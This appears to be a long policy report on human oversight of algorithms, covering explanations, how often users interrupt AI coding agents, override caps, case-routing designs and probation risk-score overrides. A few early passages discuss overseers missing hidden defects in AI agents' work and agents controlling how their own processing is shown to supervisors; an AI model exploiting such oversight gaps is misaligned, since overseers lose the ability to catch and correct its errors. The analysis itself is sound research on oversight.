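The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a reason for every grade and still followed the fair and unfair systems equally. Everyone who used a system saw these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them. It does show that explanations don't reliably lead people to reject a recommendation, even when the objectionable reason is on the screen.

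Explanations could help more when a system has used wrong data. If the Allegheny tool had displayed "no previous referrals" next to the score of a family with a long history, someone would probably have noticed the fault sooner. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff might also have trusted the tool's summary and stopped opening the original records, which had allowed them to notice errors.

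A similar problem arises when people check the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running code, editing files or sending messages. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw such agents. They did a lot of checking, including running tests and inspecting the agents' output, but they never generated the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they found defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly varied.

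So an explanation can be accurate and easy to follow without helping anyone find the mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human oversight is meaningful only if people can "independently see into the loop", but that current agents control how their own processing is presented. The Allegheny staff had that independence because they could compare the score with a separate set of records, even though they saw none of the tool's reasoning.

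### How often people stop an AI agent

People who supervise AI agents can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt when something seems wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports interruptions per turn for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

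| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% | about 9% |
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |

Experienced users check fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that the change in method could also explain the increase in interruptions, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. The figures don't establish that experienced users are better at finding mistakes.

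Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting a mistake. When Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7% of cases, users had got enough help to carry on alone. Nobody knows what share of interruptions improved the result, so these rates don't show how often users catch the agent's mistakes.

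Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that it needed less correcting, though the drop in interventions could also mean that staff were paying less attention, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with the better AI.

People also intervene less where checking is harder. On Anthropic's platform for other companies' software, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and people who try may stop reading what they approve. The software developer Simon Willison called this "confirmation fatigue" in August 2026 and argued that frequent requests for approval don't make agents safe.

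Some overseers respond by intervening earlier. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring, but they revised the agent's plan before it started work and steered it away from problems they expected. An interruption rate does not count this work, even though fixing a bad plan at the start may prevent many interruptions later.

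One advantage of studying agents is that their work can be repeated. A court can't release a defendant, observe the outcome, then go back and detain the same person instead. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replays to study AI supervisors of other agents. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor must let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It can replace only one action per run. Missing a mistake counts against the supervisor, as does disrupting an agent that would have succeeded. Researchers could test human overseers the same way.

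### What separates good overseers from poor ones

The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but some of the differences may explain their results.

| Overseers | Information beyond the algorithm's | Possible feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Other details in a written report | Only on people they released | 10% beat the algorithm |
| Call screeners | The call and correct records | Only on families they investigated | Compensated for many faulty scores |
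| Students | None | None | Corrected large errors least |
| Recruiters | Their own reading of each application | On 12 practice applications | Did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI |
| HR and banking professionals | None | None | Followed fair and unfair systems equally |

Overseers seem to need private information to find inaccurate predictions, since the students had none and made matters worse. But having it clearly isn't enough, because most bail judges had some and used it badly. The call screeners were helped by a particular kind of private information, a correct version of the data that the tool had got wrong.

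This suggests that the kind of error matters. A person can look up the past to find a wrong input, such as a missing referral, but often nobody can recognise a wrong prediction when the decision is made. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related distinction between diagnosis, where people could in principle know the truth, and prognosis, where some uncertainty always remains. An overseer of a prognostic tool has a much better chance of finding faulty records than of guessing which predictions based on accurate records will turn out wrong.

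The evidence on expertise is mixed. Experience made no detectable difference among judges. Among recruiters, it improved performance with the 75% accurate AI but reduced it with the 85% accurate and perfect ones. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more willing to rely on their own judgement, which helps only if the algorithm makes enough mistakes for them to correct.

None of these studies varied how much feedback overseers received, so the effect of feedback is uncertain. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for more feedback and for guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. But ordinary feedback can mislead. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never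 about a detained one who would not have committed any. If she learns only from the mistakes she hears about, she will become stricter without becoming more accurate.

When overrides are limited, their value depends on the kind of error the overseer faces. Suppose that 40 of the employment office's 200 wrong recommendations result from faulty records, such as a missing job or a wrong date of birth, while nobody could have foreseen the other 160. If the caseworker finds and corrects all 40, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If she then uses her last ten overrides on guesses, only about two will be right, and accuracy falls to about 83%. Without faulty records to find, she could do no better than pick files at random.

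## Do people override better when overrides are capped?

Suppose the caseworker uses 40 overrides to correct faulty records and ten more on guesses. Cutting her budget to 40 would improve her results, but only if she gave up the guesses. If she can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones, a cap removes both in equal proportion. Zhao and colleagues tested how people respond to a cap while doing their ordinary jobs.

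### Two downward overrides per vending machine

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment at a company that manages more than 59,000 vending machines and 4,000 products. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, free overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. Free overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%. Capped overrides reduced inventory by 1.28% without harming sales.

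Unrestricted overrides were probably a bad deal for the company. If a machine held 1,000 yuan of goods and sold 3,000 yuan's worth a month at a 30% margin, unrestricted overrides would reduce the money tied up in stock by about 20 yuan once, but lose about 11 yuan of margin every month.

The cap preserved about two thirds of the reduction in inventory. If workers had dropped overrides at random to stay within the cap, about two thirds of the sales loss, or roughly 0.8%, should also have remained. The experiment found no such loss, which suggests that workers kept their better overrides. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a loss the experiment could detect.

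Zhao and colleagues call this mechanism selective filtering, and they tested it by estimating local average treatment effects. Workers may override products that were going to sell badly anyway, so comparing overridden products with the rest would be misleading. A local average treatment effect instead relies on the random assignment. It is the difference in sales between workers who are allowed to override and workers who are not, divided by the difference in how often the two groups override. For example, if uncapped overrides changed 10% of products and lowered average sales by 1%, the loss would be 10% per overridden product. The calculation assumes that permission to override affects sales only through the overrides themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that workers with a cap chose better products to override.

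Workers may have achieved this by considering the same overrides as before and keeping the best two, or by examining each product more carefully because overrides were scarce. Keeping the best two is easy if a worker can compare all the products in a machine before deciding. A caseworker whose files arrive one at a time can't compare them all first, and needs something like the threshold rule of Pokharel and colleagues.

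The cap helped even though workers without a cap could have stopped after two overrides. They must have either overestimated the value of their other overrides or had some reason besides profit to make them, such as saving themselves work by carrying fewer bottles to a machine.

The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products in their growth stage. Experience made no detectable difference among the bail judges, but vending workers may get better feedback, since they can see what is left in a machine when they return. If past sales are a poor guide to future demand for growing products, an algorithm that relies on past sales has less of an advantage, which would help explain the larger gains there. In a simulation, a personalised version of the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but this is weaker evidence than the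 experiment because no worker has used that version.

### Why the direction of the cap matters

The cap applied only to downward overrides, and research on other shops suggests these are the most worth limiting. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines why staff order less than an automated system proposes just after a product has sold out, when one might expect them to order more. It attributes this to censorship bias. If a shop sells all 12 of its yoghurts by noon, its records show sales of 12, even if 20 customers wanted one. A manager who treats 12 as the demand will order too few and run out again. The study's data analysis indicates that blocking the downward overrides most prone to this bias would prevent some of these shortages with a reasonable increase in stock.

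Upward overrides can be better justified. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* found that managers often ordered popular items earlier than the system recommended, or in larger amounts. In interviews, managers suggested they did this because they expected demand to rise. A cap on upward overrides might therefore have stopped managers from using some of their most useful knowledge.

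The employment office can't use the vending result to decide which direction of override to cap, because that depends on which kind of mistake the office considers worse. The experiment also tested only a cap of two, so a cap of one or five might have worked better.

### A small right to override makes people accept a model

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, concerns a different benefit of limited overrides. Many people refuse to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if they would make more mistakes without it. The researchers asked whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could make limited changes to its forecasts.

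In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model based on the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model or rely entirely on their own forecasts. If they chose the model, one group could not change its forecasts, another could overrule up to 10 of the 20, and a third could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

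The table shows how many people chose the model in this study and in two larger online experiments.

| Experiment | No right to change forecasts | Could overrule 10 of 20 | Could adjust every forecast slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test, laboratory | 32% | 73% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 77% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Maths test, online | 47% | – | 71%, 71% and 68% (by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |

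In the airline experiment, 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing passengers. This was the second study in an earlier draft of the paper. The published article replaces it with the online maths test and refers to a replication in its supplement that used a different forecasting task, apparently the airline experiment. The main text therefore omits the result least favourable to a cap on the number of overrides.

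In the laboratory, people who could change some forecasts were more accurate than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. In the airline experiment, many more people chose the model when they could overrule ten forecasts than when they could overrule none, but they did no better. People who could overrule ten forecasts did worse than people who could use the forecasts freely. People who could adjust each forecast by up to five ranks earned larger bonuses than those with ten overrides, but their advantage over people who could change none was only marginally significant (p = 0.097).

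The draft gives two reasons for the poor result. The people who rejected the model despite being allowed ten overrides were especially bad forecasters, with an average error of 9.0 ranks. The people who accepted it made some large changes to its forecasts. The groups with ten overrides and with none had almost the same average error. Assuming the two averages were equal, people who used the model and overruled some of its forecasts were off by about 5.2 ranks on average, compared with 4.3 for the model alone. The overrides therefore removed much of the benefit of getting people to use the model.

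The advantage of free use is harder to interpret because everyone in that group saw the model's forecasts, whereas people in the other groups who rejected the model never saw them. Some of the difference probably comes from seeing the forecasts rather than from having no cap.

Most people left some of their overrides unused. Those who chose the model with ten overrides changed 8.5 forecasts on average in the laboratory, where 39% used all ten, and 7.4 in the airline experiment, where 31% did. People also made smaller changes than the limit allowed. With a limit of 10 percentiles they moved forecasts by 5.0 on average, but with a limit of 2 they moved them by only 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues found this surprising, because people who wanted to make changes of 5 percentiles should have used nearly all of a 2-percentile allowance. People may treat the limit as a hint about how much change is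 reasonable. If so, an unused allowance is poor evidence that a cap had no effect.

### Why the two sets of results don't conflict

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a cap improves people's overrides. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly tested whether limited power to override a model makes people choose to use it when they could refuse.

The forecasters had no information that the model lacked, so the best number of overrides was close to zero and a cap could only limit how much accuracy they lost by overriding. Sele and Chugunova's participants in Zurich, who had much the same task, also made recommendations less accurate by adjusting them. The vending workers could visit the machines, and their results suggest that they had information the algorithm lacked.

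In the forecasting experiments, letting people override the model improved accuracy only because they were also free to reject it. Most overseers don't have that choice, since a recommendation takes effect unless they change it. When Dietvorst and colleagues removed the choice in the first half of their third study, people who had to use the model's exact forecasts were more accurate than those who could adjust them freely. They were also slightly more accurate than those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

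An employer might still have reason to allow adjustments. People who had to use the model's exact forecasts were less satisfied than the rest, and people who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those with no limit. In the second half of the study, participants chose how to make their remaining forecasts. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model.

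The same team replicated the main effect with one other forecasting task. According to the article, professional forecasters would be an especially informative group to study next, since its participants were mostly online workers with at most about a dollar at stake.

### Capping the number or the size of changes

The forecasting experiments don't fairly compare capping the number of overrides with capping their size, because the number cap was much looser. If people may change each forecast by at most d, the average change is at most d. If they may overrule a share ε of forecasts, and the largest possible change is M, the average change is at most εM. In the airline experiment, the size cap limited the average change to 5 ranks. The number cap limited it to 24.5 ranks, because people could change half the forecasts by up to 49 ranks. A cap of two overrides in 20 forecasts would have been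 about as strict as the size cap.

Whether it is better to cap the number of overrides or their size depends on how the algorithm's errors are distributed. Suppose a vending machine holds 20 products, and a shop next door has started selling two of them at half price. The algorithm proposes 15 bottles too many for each of those two products and is off by one bottle for each of the other 18, a total error of 48 bottles. A worker with two overrides of any size can correct the two large errors and reduce the total to 18. A worker who can change every product, but by at most two bottles each, can reduce it to 26 only by noticing all 18 one-bottle errors. If this worker notices only the shop's discount, the total falls to 44.

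A size cap is safer when the overseer has no special knowledge, because even a foolish change does little harm. But it blocks the large corrections for which private information is most useful. The draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced errors, while their small ones were unnecessary. Such companies would do better to limit the number of changes rather than their size.

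### Trust without control

People will accept a model in return for a very small right to change it, which is convenient for employers but also concerning. A limit of 2 percentiles lets a forecaster remove at most 11% of an average error of 17.5. Yet almost as many people chose to use the model under that limit as under a limit of 10 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues also report a replication that capped the number of forecasts people could change, and people again cared little about the size of the cap.

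People in these experiments were right to trust the model, and they earned more by using it. But being able to adjust forecasts may make people more willing to use them even when the source isn't good or isn't an algorithm. In a supplementary experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised their use of a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and of another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

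Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also affected how people judged it afterwards. In the third study, 30% of those who had been able to adjust forecasts later chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. (People who couldn't adjust forecasts made none of their own, so they had less opportunity to discover how hard the task was.) According to the earlier draft, only people who couldn't adjust forecasts became significantly less satisfied with their method after learning how large its errors were. Tolerance of errors is useful if the algorithm is good, but it may also mean that staff who can make small changes take longer to complain about a faulty one.

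People can overestimate their control even when nobody restricts them. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a policy with an AI agent and recommend whether the policy should continue. At each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists could choose either, but they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

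Both options were defensible, so the specialists were not wrong to agree. But their sense of ownership was a poor measure of how much they had decided. An employment office could measure its caseworkers' control the same way, by showing them different recommendations for similar invented files and checking how closely their final decisions followed the recommendations.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that rules which assume effective oversight give agencies a false sense of security when they adopt algorithms, and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the resulting harm. A small override budget could worsen this problem if managers cite it as a safeguard without checking what it achieves.

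### Letting the system choose the cases

An organisation can decide in advance which cases a person handles, for example by type, instead of letting an overseer choose which recommendations to change. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* describes research at Alibaba that found algorithms best for managing slow-moving goods, which leaves human buyers more time for top sellers. Buyers in that research could not override the algorithms' decisions.

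*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) developed a way to choose case by case and tested it on people who judged whether statements were true or false. An AI system estimated the probability x that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements with an estimate of 90%, for example, were true.

If the system decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate gives the right answer. The system should decide alone whenever

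V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

Suppose people who see an estimate of 95% are right 90% of the time. The system should decide these cases, because it would be right 95% of the time on its own. If people who see an estimate of 55% are right 70% of the time, a person should decide. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the system, because she could copy its answer whenever she had nothing better to go on. So automation improves accuracy in this model only because people give the system's estimates too little weight.

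The participants did that. When the AI was confident, they were right less often than it was, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was rather than because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort in these cases, though this only slightly affected the quality of their information. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's estimate, but leaving out the estimate worked almost as well.

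Agarwal and colleagues used their method to predict how well five policies would work, then tested all five in a second round. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The method also accounts for how people's thinking changes when they know which cases they will get. For example, a fact-checker who receives only difficult statements should expect the truth to be less obvious. Agarwal and colleagues say earlier research on dividing cases between people and algorithms ignored this.

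The gain from involving people may shrink as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used the original participants' accuracy, rather than a new experiment, to estimate what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy would give people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

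### When each design should work best

An override budget limits how many decisions a person can change, but she may still have to read every file. If she is instead assigned only some of the cases, she has fewer files to read and can decide those cases however she likes. Which is better depends partly on whether harmful changes or a lack of time is the bigger problem.

Suppose the employment office's algorithm is right for 95% of 600 job seekers and 57.5% of the other 400, the uncertain group, which gives the usual 800 right recommendations. The caseworker, deciding alone, is right for 70% of the uncertain group. Each uncertain file she decides adds 0.125 right decisions on average, so 80 files add ten. Under the override budget, 50 overrides with a hit rate of 60% also add ten, but she has to read all 1,000 files to find them. If she had time to decide all 400 uncertain files, accuracy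 would rise to 85%, which 50 overrides could match only if every one were right.

Her time is limited, so the office should give her the files where she can improve most on the algorithm's predictions, which aren't necessarily the ones where the algorithm is least certain. If neither she nor the algorithm can predict whether a job seeker will find work, her time is better spent on another file where the algorithm is 65% likely to be right and she is 85% likely.

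This design works badly when the algorithm is confidently wrong. The call screeners in Allegheny County noticed faulty scores because they handled every call. If the county had automated the calls with confident scores, the same data fault could have caused mistakes that nobody saw. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate estimates as conditions slowly change, but a sudden data fault may cause harm before the designer can do so. Letting a person choose what to override is therefore more useful when she has separate records, or learns things in an interview, that the algorithm's confidence doesn't reflect.

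If an organisation can predict which overrides will be harmful, it can block those and allow the rest. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes such an experiment at Zalando, a European online retailer where managers can override the prices that algorithms set. The company used forecasts of profit margins to identify products on which human changes would probably do badly, and blocked changes to them. A numerical cap requires no forecast, but it relies on workers to know which of their overrides are best, as the vending workers apparently did. Where overseers have no useful knowledge and can't refuse the algorithm, the most accurate policy is to allow no overrides.

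The employment office could combine the designs by giving the caseworker uncertain files to decide and a random sample of confident ones to check. Suppose a new data fault affects 60 of the 600 confident files. A sample of 50 would include about five. Correcting those five would barely change the office's accuracy. But if the caseworker recognised and reported their common cause, management could fix the data and correct the other 55 without using any overrides.

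## What happens where institutions restrict overrides?

Probation has the longest record of restricted overrides. Probation officers supervise people who are serving a sentence in the community or have left prison, and many probation services use a risk score to decide how closely to supervise each person. These services ask for written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, and they tell officers that overrides should be rare. They seldom set a hard cap like the one on vending-machine workers.

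### Federal probation in the United States

Federal officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which scores a person from 0 to 18 using 15 facts about them. A score of up to 5 means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. Officers can make a "policy" override for people who have committed sex offences, are persistently violent, have a severe mental illness, or are young with a long criminal record. Any other override is "discretionary" and needs a full written justification. A supervisor must approve both kinds.

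Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people whom officers assessed with a risk assessment tool between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the tool for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of those overrides raised the risk level. The researchers checked whether police arrested each person for a new offence within two years.

They measured accuracy with a statistic called the AUC. Suppose we pick one person at random from those whom police rearrested and another from those they didn't. The AUC is the probability that the first person had the higher risk level, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

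| Type of override | People | AUC of the tool's level | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These figures cover only the people whose level officers changed, so the loss of accuracy across the whole caseload was probably much smaller.

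Most of the loss came from the sex-offence policy, under which officers moved 93% of the people it covered to the highest level. Because nearly everyone in this group had the same level, it couldn't distinguish those who would reoffend from those who wouldn't, and its AUC had to be close to 0.5. The discretionary overrides are a better test of officers' judgement, and they reduced the AUC by only 0.04.

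Even that figure doesn't show whether the overrides were justified, because it compares overridden people only with each other. If officers had raised everyone by one level, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed almost the same, even if every increase had been unnecessary. A better comparison would be between overridden people and those who had the same score but whose level officers didn't change.

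To make such a comparison, Cohen and colleagues matched 25,180 overridden people with others of similar score, age, sex, race and district. They report that the overridden people had about 60% lower odds of rearrest. But their model compares people at the same final level, so it compares people who scored low and were moved to high with people who scored high. Those moved up would have fewer arrests even if officers had chosen them at random.

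Comparing people by their original level is more informative. The first column below shows the rates that the model's coefficients imply, and the second shows the rates that the study reports.

| Level according to the tool | Rearrested, no override | Rearrested, override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 6% | 7% |
| Low/moderate | about 18% | 19% |
| Moderate | about 29% | 28% |

People whose risk classifications were overridden therefore seem to have been about as likely to reoffend as their scores indicated. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten reached the same conclusion from 58,524 earlier assessments in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016).

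Another possible explanation is that officers correctly identified riskier people, and closer supervision then prevented some of their crimes. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels. That argument fails because both figures count the same arrests of the same people, so they couldn't have differed. Still, the explanation seems unlikely, since supervision would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly at three different levels.

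The overall override rate was 10.6%, but it was much higher for one small group. People whose current conviction was for a sexual offence made up 3.1% of the caseload but 26.3% of the overrides, which implies that officers overrode the tool for roughly 90% of them. This is the same small-group effect seen at the employment office, but on a national scale.

### Canada and Ohio

Studies of other services have found similar losses of accuracy. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found that adjusted risk levels in Ontario generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found the same for young offenders in Ohio, although Cohen and colleagues note that the difference wasn't statistically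 significant. Cohen and colleagues also summarise Guay and Parent's study of Canadians on probation or released from custody, in which most overrides lowered the risk level.

| Service | People | Override rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% upward |
| Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% upward |
| Ohio, juveniles | 11,008 | 7% | – |
| Quebec (Guay and Parent) | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% downward |

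In Guay and Parent's study, as in the federal study, the AUC fell among people whose risk level had been changed by officers. Officers rarely used overrides and were willing to lower risk levels, but this was evidently not enough to make their overrides accurate. This result rests on only 237 overrides.

The vending-machine experiment suggested that workers choose better overrides when they are allowed fewer. The probation studies can't confirm or refute this, because nobody randomly assigned officers to stricter or looser rules, and the services differ in their tools, staff and clients as well as in their override rates.

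### Why most overrides raise the risk level

Only a very small part of the imbalance arises because officers can't lower a level that is already the lowest, as it was for about a third of the people in the federal study. Officers raised the level of about 1 in 9 people whose level could go up, and lowered it for about 1 in 700 of those whose level could go down.

Fear of blame is a more plausible reason. If an officer leaves a man at low risk and he commits a serious crime, everyone can see the mistake and find out who made it. If the officer raises the man's risk level needlessly, the man is supervised more closely and the service wastes some staff time, but nothing reveals the mistake. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers consider sex offenders untreatable and want the system to "err on the side of caution". The Quebec figures suggest that officers don't always yield to such pressure.

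Needless supervision can also do harm. McCafferty cites research suggesting that young people may become more likely to offend if the justice system treats them as a higher risk than they are.

The other main reason is policy, and slightly more than half of the federal overrides followed from rules about particular kinds of people. These overrides reflect the strategic decision-maker's judgement more than the overseer's, since the organisation had decided that its tool shouldn't apply to certain offences. Later research found that the tool did predict reoffending by people convicted of sex offences, and that police rearrested many of them less often than the average person under supervision. The federal system then changed its policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a level.

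A county in California sets different limits. San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) allows an override if a person's offence causes substantial concern for the community, but this reason isn't meant for whole categories such as sex offences. Officers can also request a temporary override of up to 90 days, which gives them time to deal with a specific problem or decide whether to score the person again. The time limit makes an unnecessary increase less harmful, because someone has to justify keeping it.

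More than half of the reasons officers wrote for discretionary federal overrides concerned facts the tool had already counted, such as criminal history and failure to comply with supervision. Substance abuse was the most common, appearing in 25% of the overrides for which the researchers could identify a reason. An officer who believes the tool gives drug use too little weight may be right in a particular case, but if the tool has weighted it correctly, the officer is counting the same problem twice.

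### When predictive accuracy is the wrong test

An officer may override a risk level without disagreeing with the prediction, because two people who are equally likely to be arrested again may need very different supervision. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, analysed overrides among 15,744 offenders in Quebec and concluded that overrides stem from a perceived mismatch between predicting risk and managing it. Under the San Luis Obispo procedure, for example, an officer can request closer supervision because a person is suicidal or is still threatening a victim they live with.

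The federal study counted any new arrest, whether for a felony or a misdemeanour. Overrides intended to prevent a rare but terrible crime could be worthwhile even if most of the people they applied to would never have committed one. We can't tell from the study whether any of the overrides prevented such a crime.

Juvenile detention provides clearer examples. When police in Nebraska want to detain a young person, a probation officer completes a risk assessment that recommends release, release with restrictions, or detention. Voices for Children, an advocacy group, reported that 578 of the 1,191 young people detained between September 2013 and August 2014 had scores that would have allowed their release. In 11.7% of overrides, the recorded reason was that a parent was unwilling to take the child home.

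The prediction may have been accurate in those cases, but that doesn't mean detention was right, because a child whom nobody collects ends up in a cell whatever the tool predicted. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide for agencies that design such tools, recommends recording separately whether staff couldn't find a parent, the parent couldn't come immediately, or the parent refused. If many overrides have these causes, the agency may need to put more effort into finding and persuading parents.

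The right test of an override therefore depends on the officer's reason for it. If an officer thinks a person is more dangerous than the score indicates, we should check whether such people reoffend more than others with the same score. If an officer detains a child who has nowhere to go, we should ask whether detention was the least harmful option available. Some federal officers raised a person's risk level because electronic monitoring would create more work. A service could avoid confusing risk with workload by recording a person's risk and the amount of supervision they need as separate decisions.

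### How many overrides are too many?

Several official documents give a number:

- The Casey Foundation's guide warns that the whole screening process suffers if staff detain more than 15% of the young people whose scores don't call for detention.
- The Texas Commission on Jail Standards' *Monthly Classification Audit Log* (2019) counts an override rate as acceptable if it is below 15% of the jail's population.
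- *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment*, a briefing from the US National Institute of Corrections, says that discretionary overrides should occur for 5% to 15% of prisoners.

Cohen and colleagues report that developers of risk tools have suggested a maximum override rate of 10%, or even 2% to 3%, and that researchers have not yet determined an ideal rate.

These numbers are standards for reviewing an institution's decisions, and officers can still override the algorithm after the institution passes the limit. The 5% minimum is unusual, but it makes sense if managers worry that staff who never override aren't checking the scores.

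Override rates are also hard to compare because they are percentages of different groups of cases. In a 2005 trial in Clark County, Nevada, staff detained 73 of the 115 young people whose scores didn't call for detention, and released 3 of the 192 who scored for detention or faced it automatically. The Casey Foundation's method divides the 73 detentions by the 115 cases, which gives an override rate of 64%. Dividing all 76 overrides by all 307 cases gives 25%.

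The choice of denominator can determine whether an agency passes. Suppose only 20 of those 307 young people had scored below the threshold and staff had detained all of them. Overrides would have made up less than 7% of all cases but 100% of low-scoring cases.

### When staff ignore the target

Requiring approval for overrides can do little to limit them. In Nebraska, probation officers need a supervisor's consent for every override. *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,604 cases from 2019 to 2024 and found that officers had overridden 33% of recommendations upward and 7% downward. The study cites 10% as the best-practice limit. Override rates ranged from 13% in one district to about two thirds in another, although all districts used the same tool and approval rule.

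Officers explained some of this in focus groups. In some districts, judges expected them to detain anyone with a warrant. Police sometimes refused to drive a child to another placement, and several officers said that shelter beds had become scarce since the pandemic. A shortage of places could also have the opposite effect, with a child whose score indicated a placement outside the home being sent home with an electronic monitor. A supervisor faces the same judges and the same lack of beds as the officer, so has little reason to refuse an override.

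Nebraska's tool also predicted badly. Among young people released within 72 hours, its score had an AUC of 0.43 for missing a court date and 0.47 for a new referral to probation, both worse than guessing. This may be partly because judges released only those high scorers who seemed safe. But the results were nearly as poor when the researchers also tracked young people released after longer detention.

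Hamilton and colleagues conclude that overrides made these poor predictions slightly worse. They base this on the score working better in the cases officers overrode (AUCs of 0.52 and 0.53) than in those they didn't (0.40 and 0.44). This suggests that officers didn't pick out the tool's worst mistakes. But the comparison doesn't directly measure whether the officers' own decisions were any better, and a score with an AUC of 0.53 is hardly worth following.

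A limit of 10% would have forced officers to follow this tool in at least 90% of cases. Any cap on overrides relies on the recommendations being good enough to follow as often as the cap requires, so an organisation should check their quality before enforcing one.

Restricting overrides can also encourage staff to change the score instead. Nebraska's tool lets officers add a point for an unlisted "other" aggravating factor, which one officer described as a way to get a point whenever one was needed. Another said police sometimes asked how to change the charge to get a different result. Cohen and colleagues warn that a ban on overrides could lead probation officers to manipulate scores or supervise people more closely than their official level requires.

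The Casey Foundation's guide recommends openly letting staff add or subtract a limited number of points for listed circumstances, because this reduces the need for overrides. In Santa Clara County, California, the limit was 3 points either way on a scale where 10 points meant detention. Staff adjusted the score on 132 of 293 forms in a 2003 trial, but only 11 of those adjustments moved a young person across the detention threshold. People who could adjust a forecast by a few percentiles also made frequent adjustments that changed few decisions.

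Overrides can become so common that the score hardly affects placement. According to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population*, 65% of prisoners in one group and 47% in another scored for the lowest security level in February 2024, but only 4% and 5%, respectively, were at that level. At least nine in ten of the prisoners who scored for it must have been placed at a stricter level.

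### Austria's employment algorithm

European public systems have tended to have the opposite problem, in that staff could override the algorithm freely but seldom did. People worried that this would happen with Austria's system before it started.

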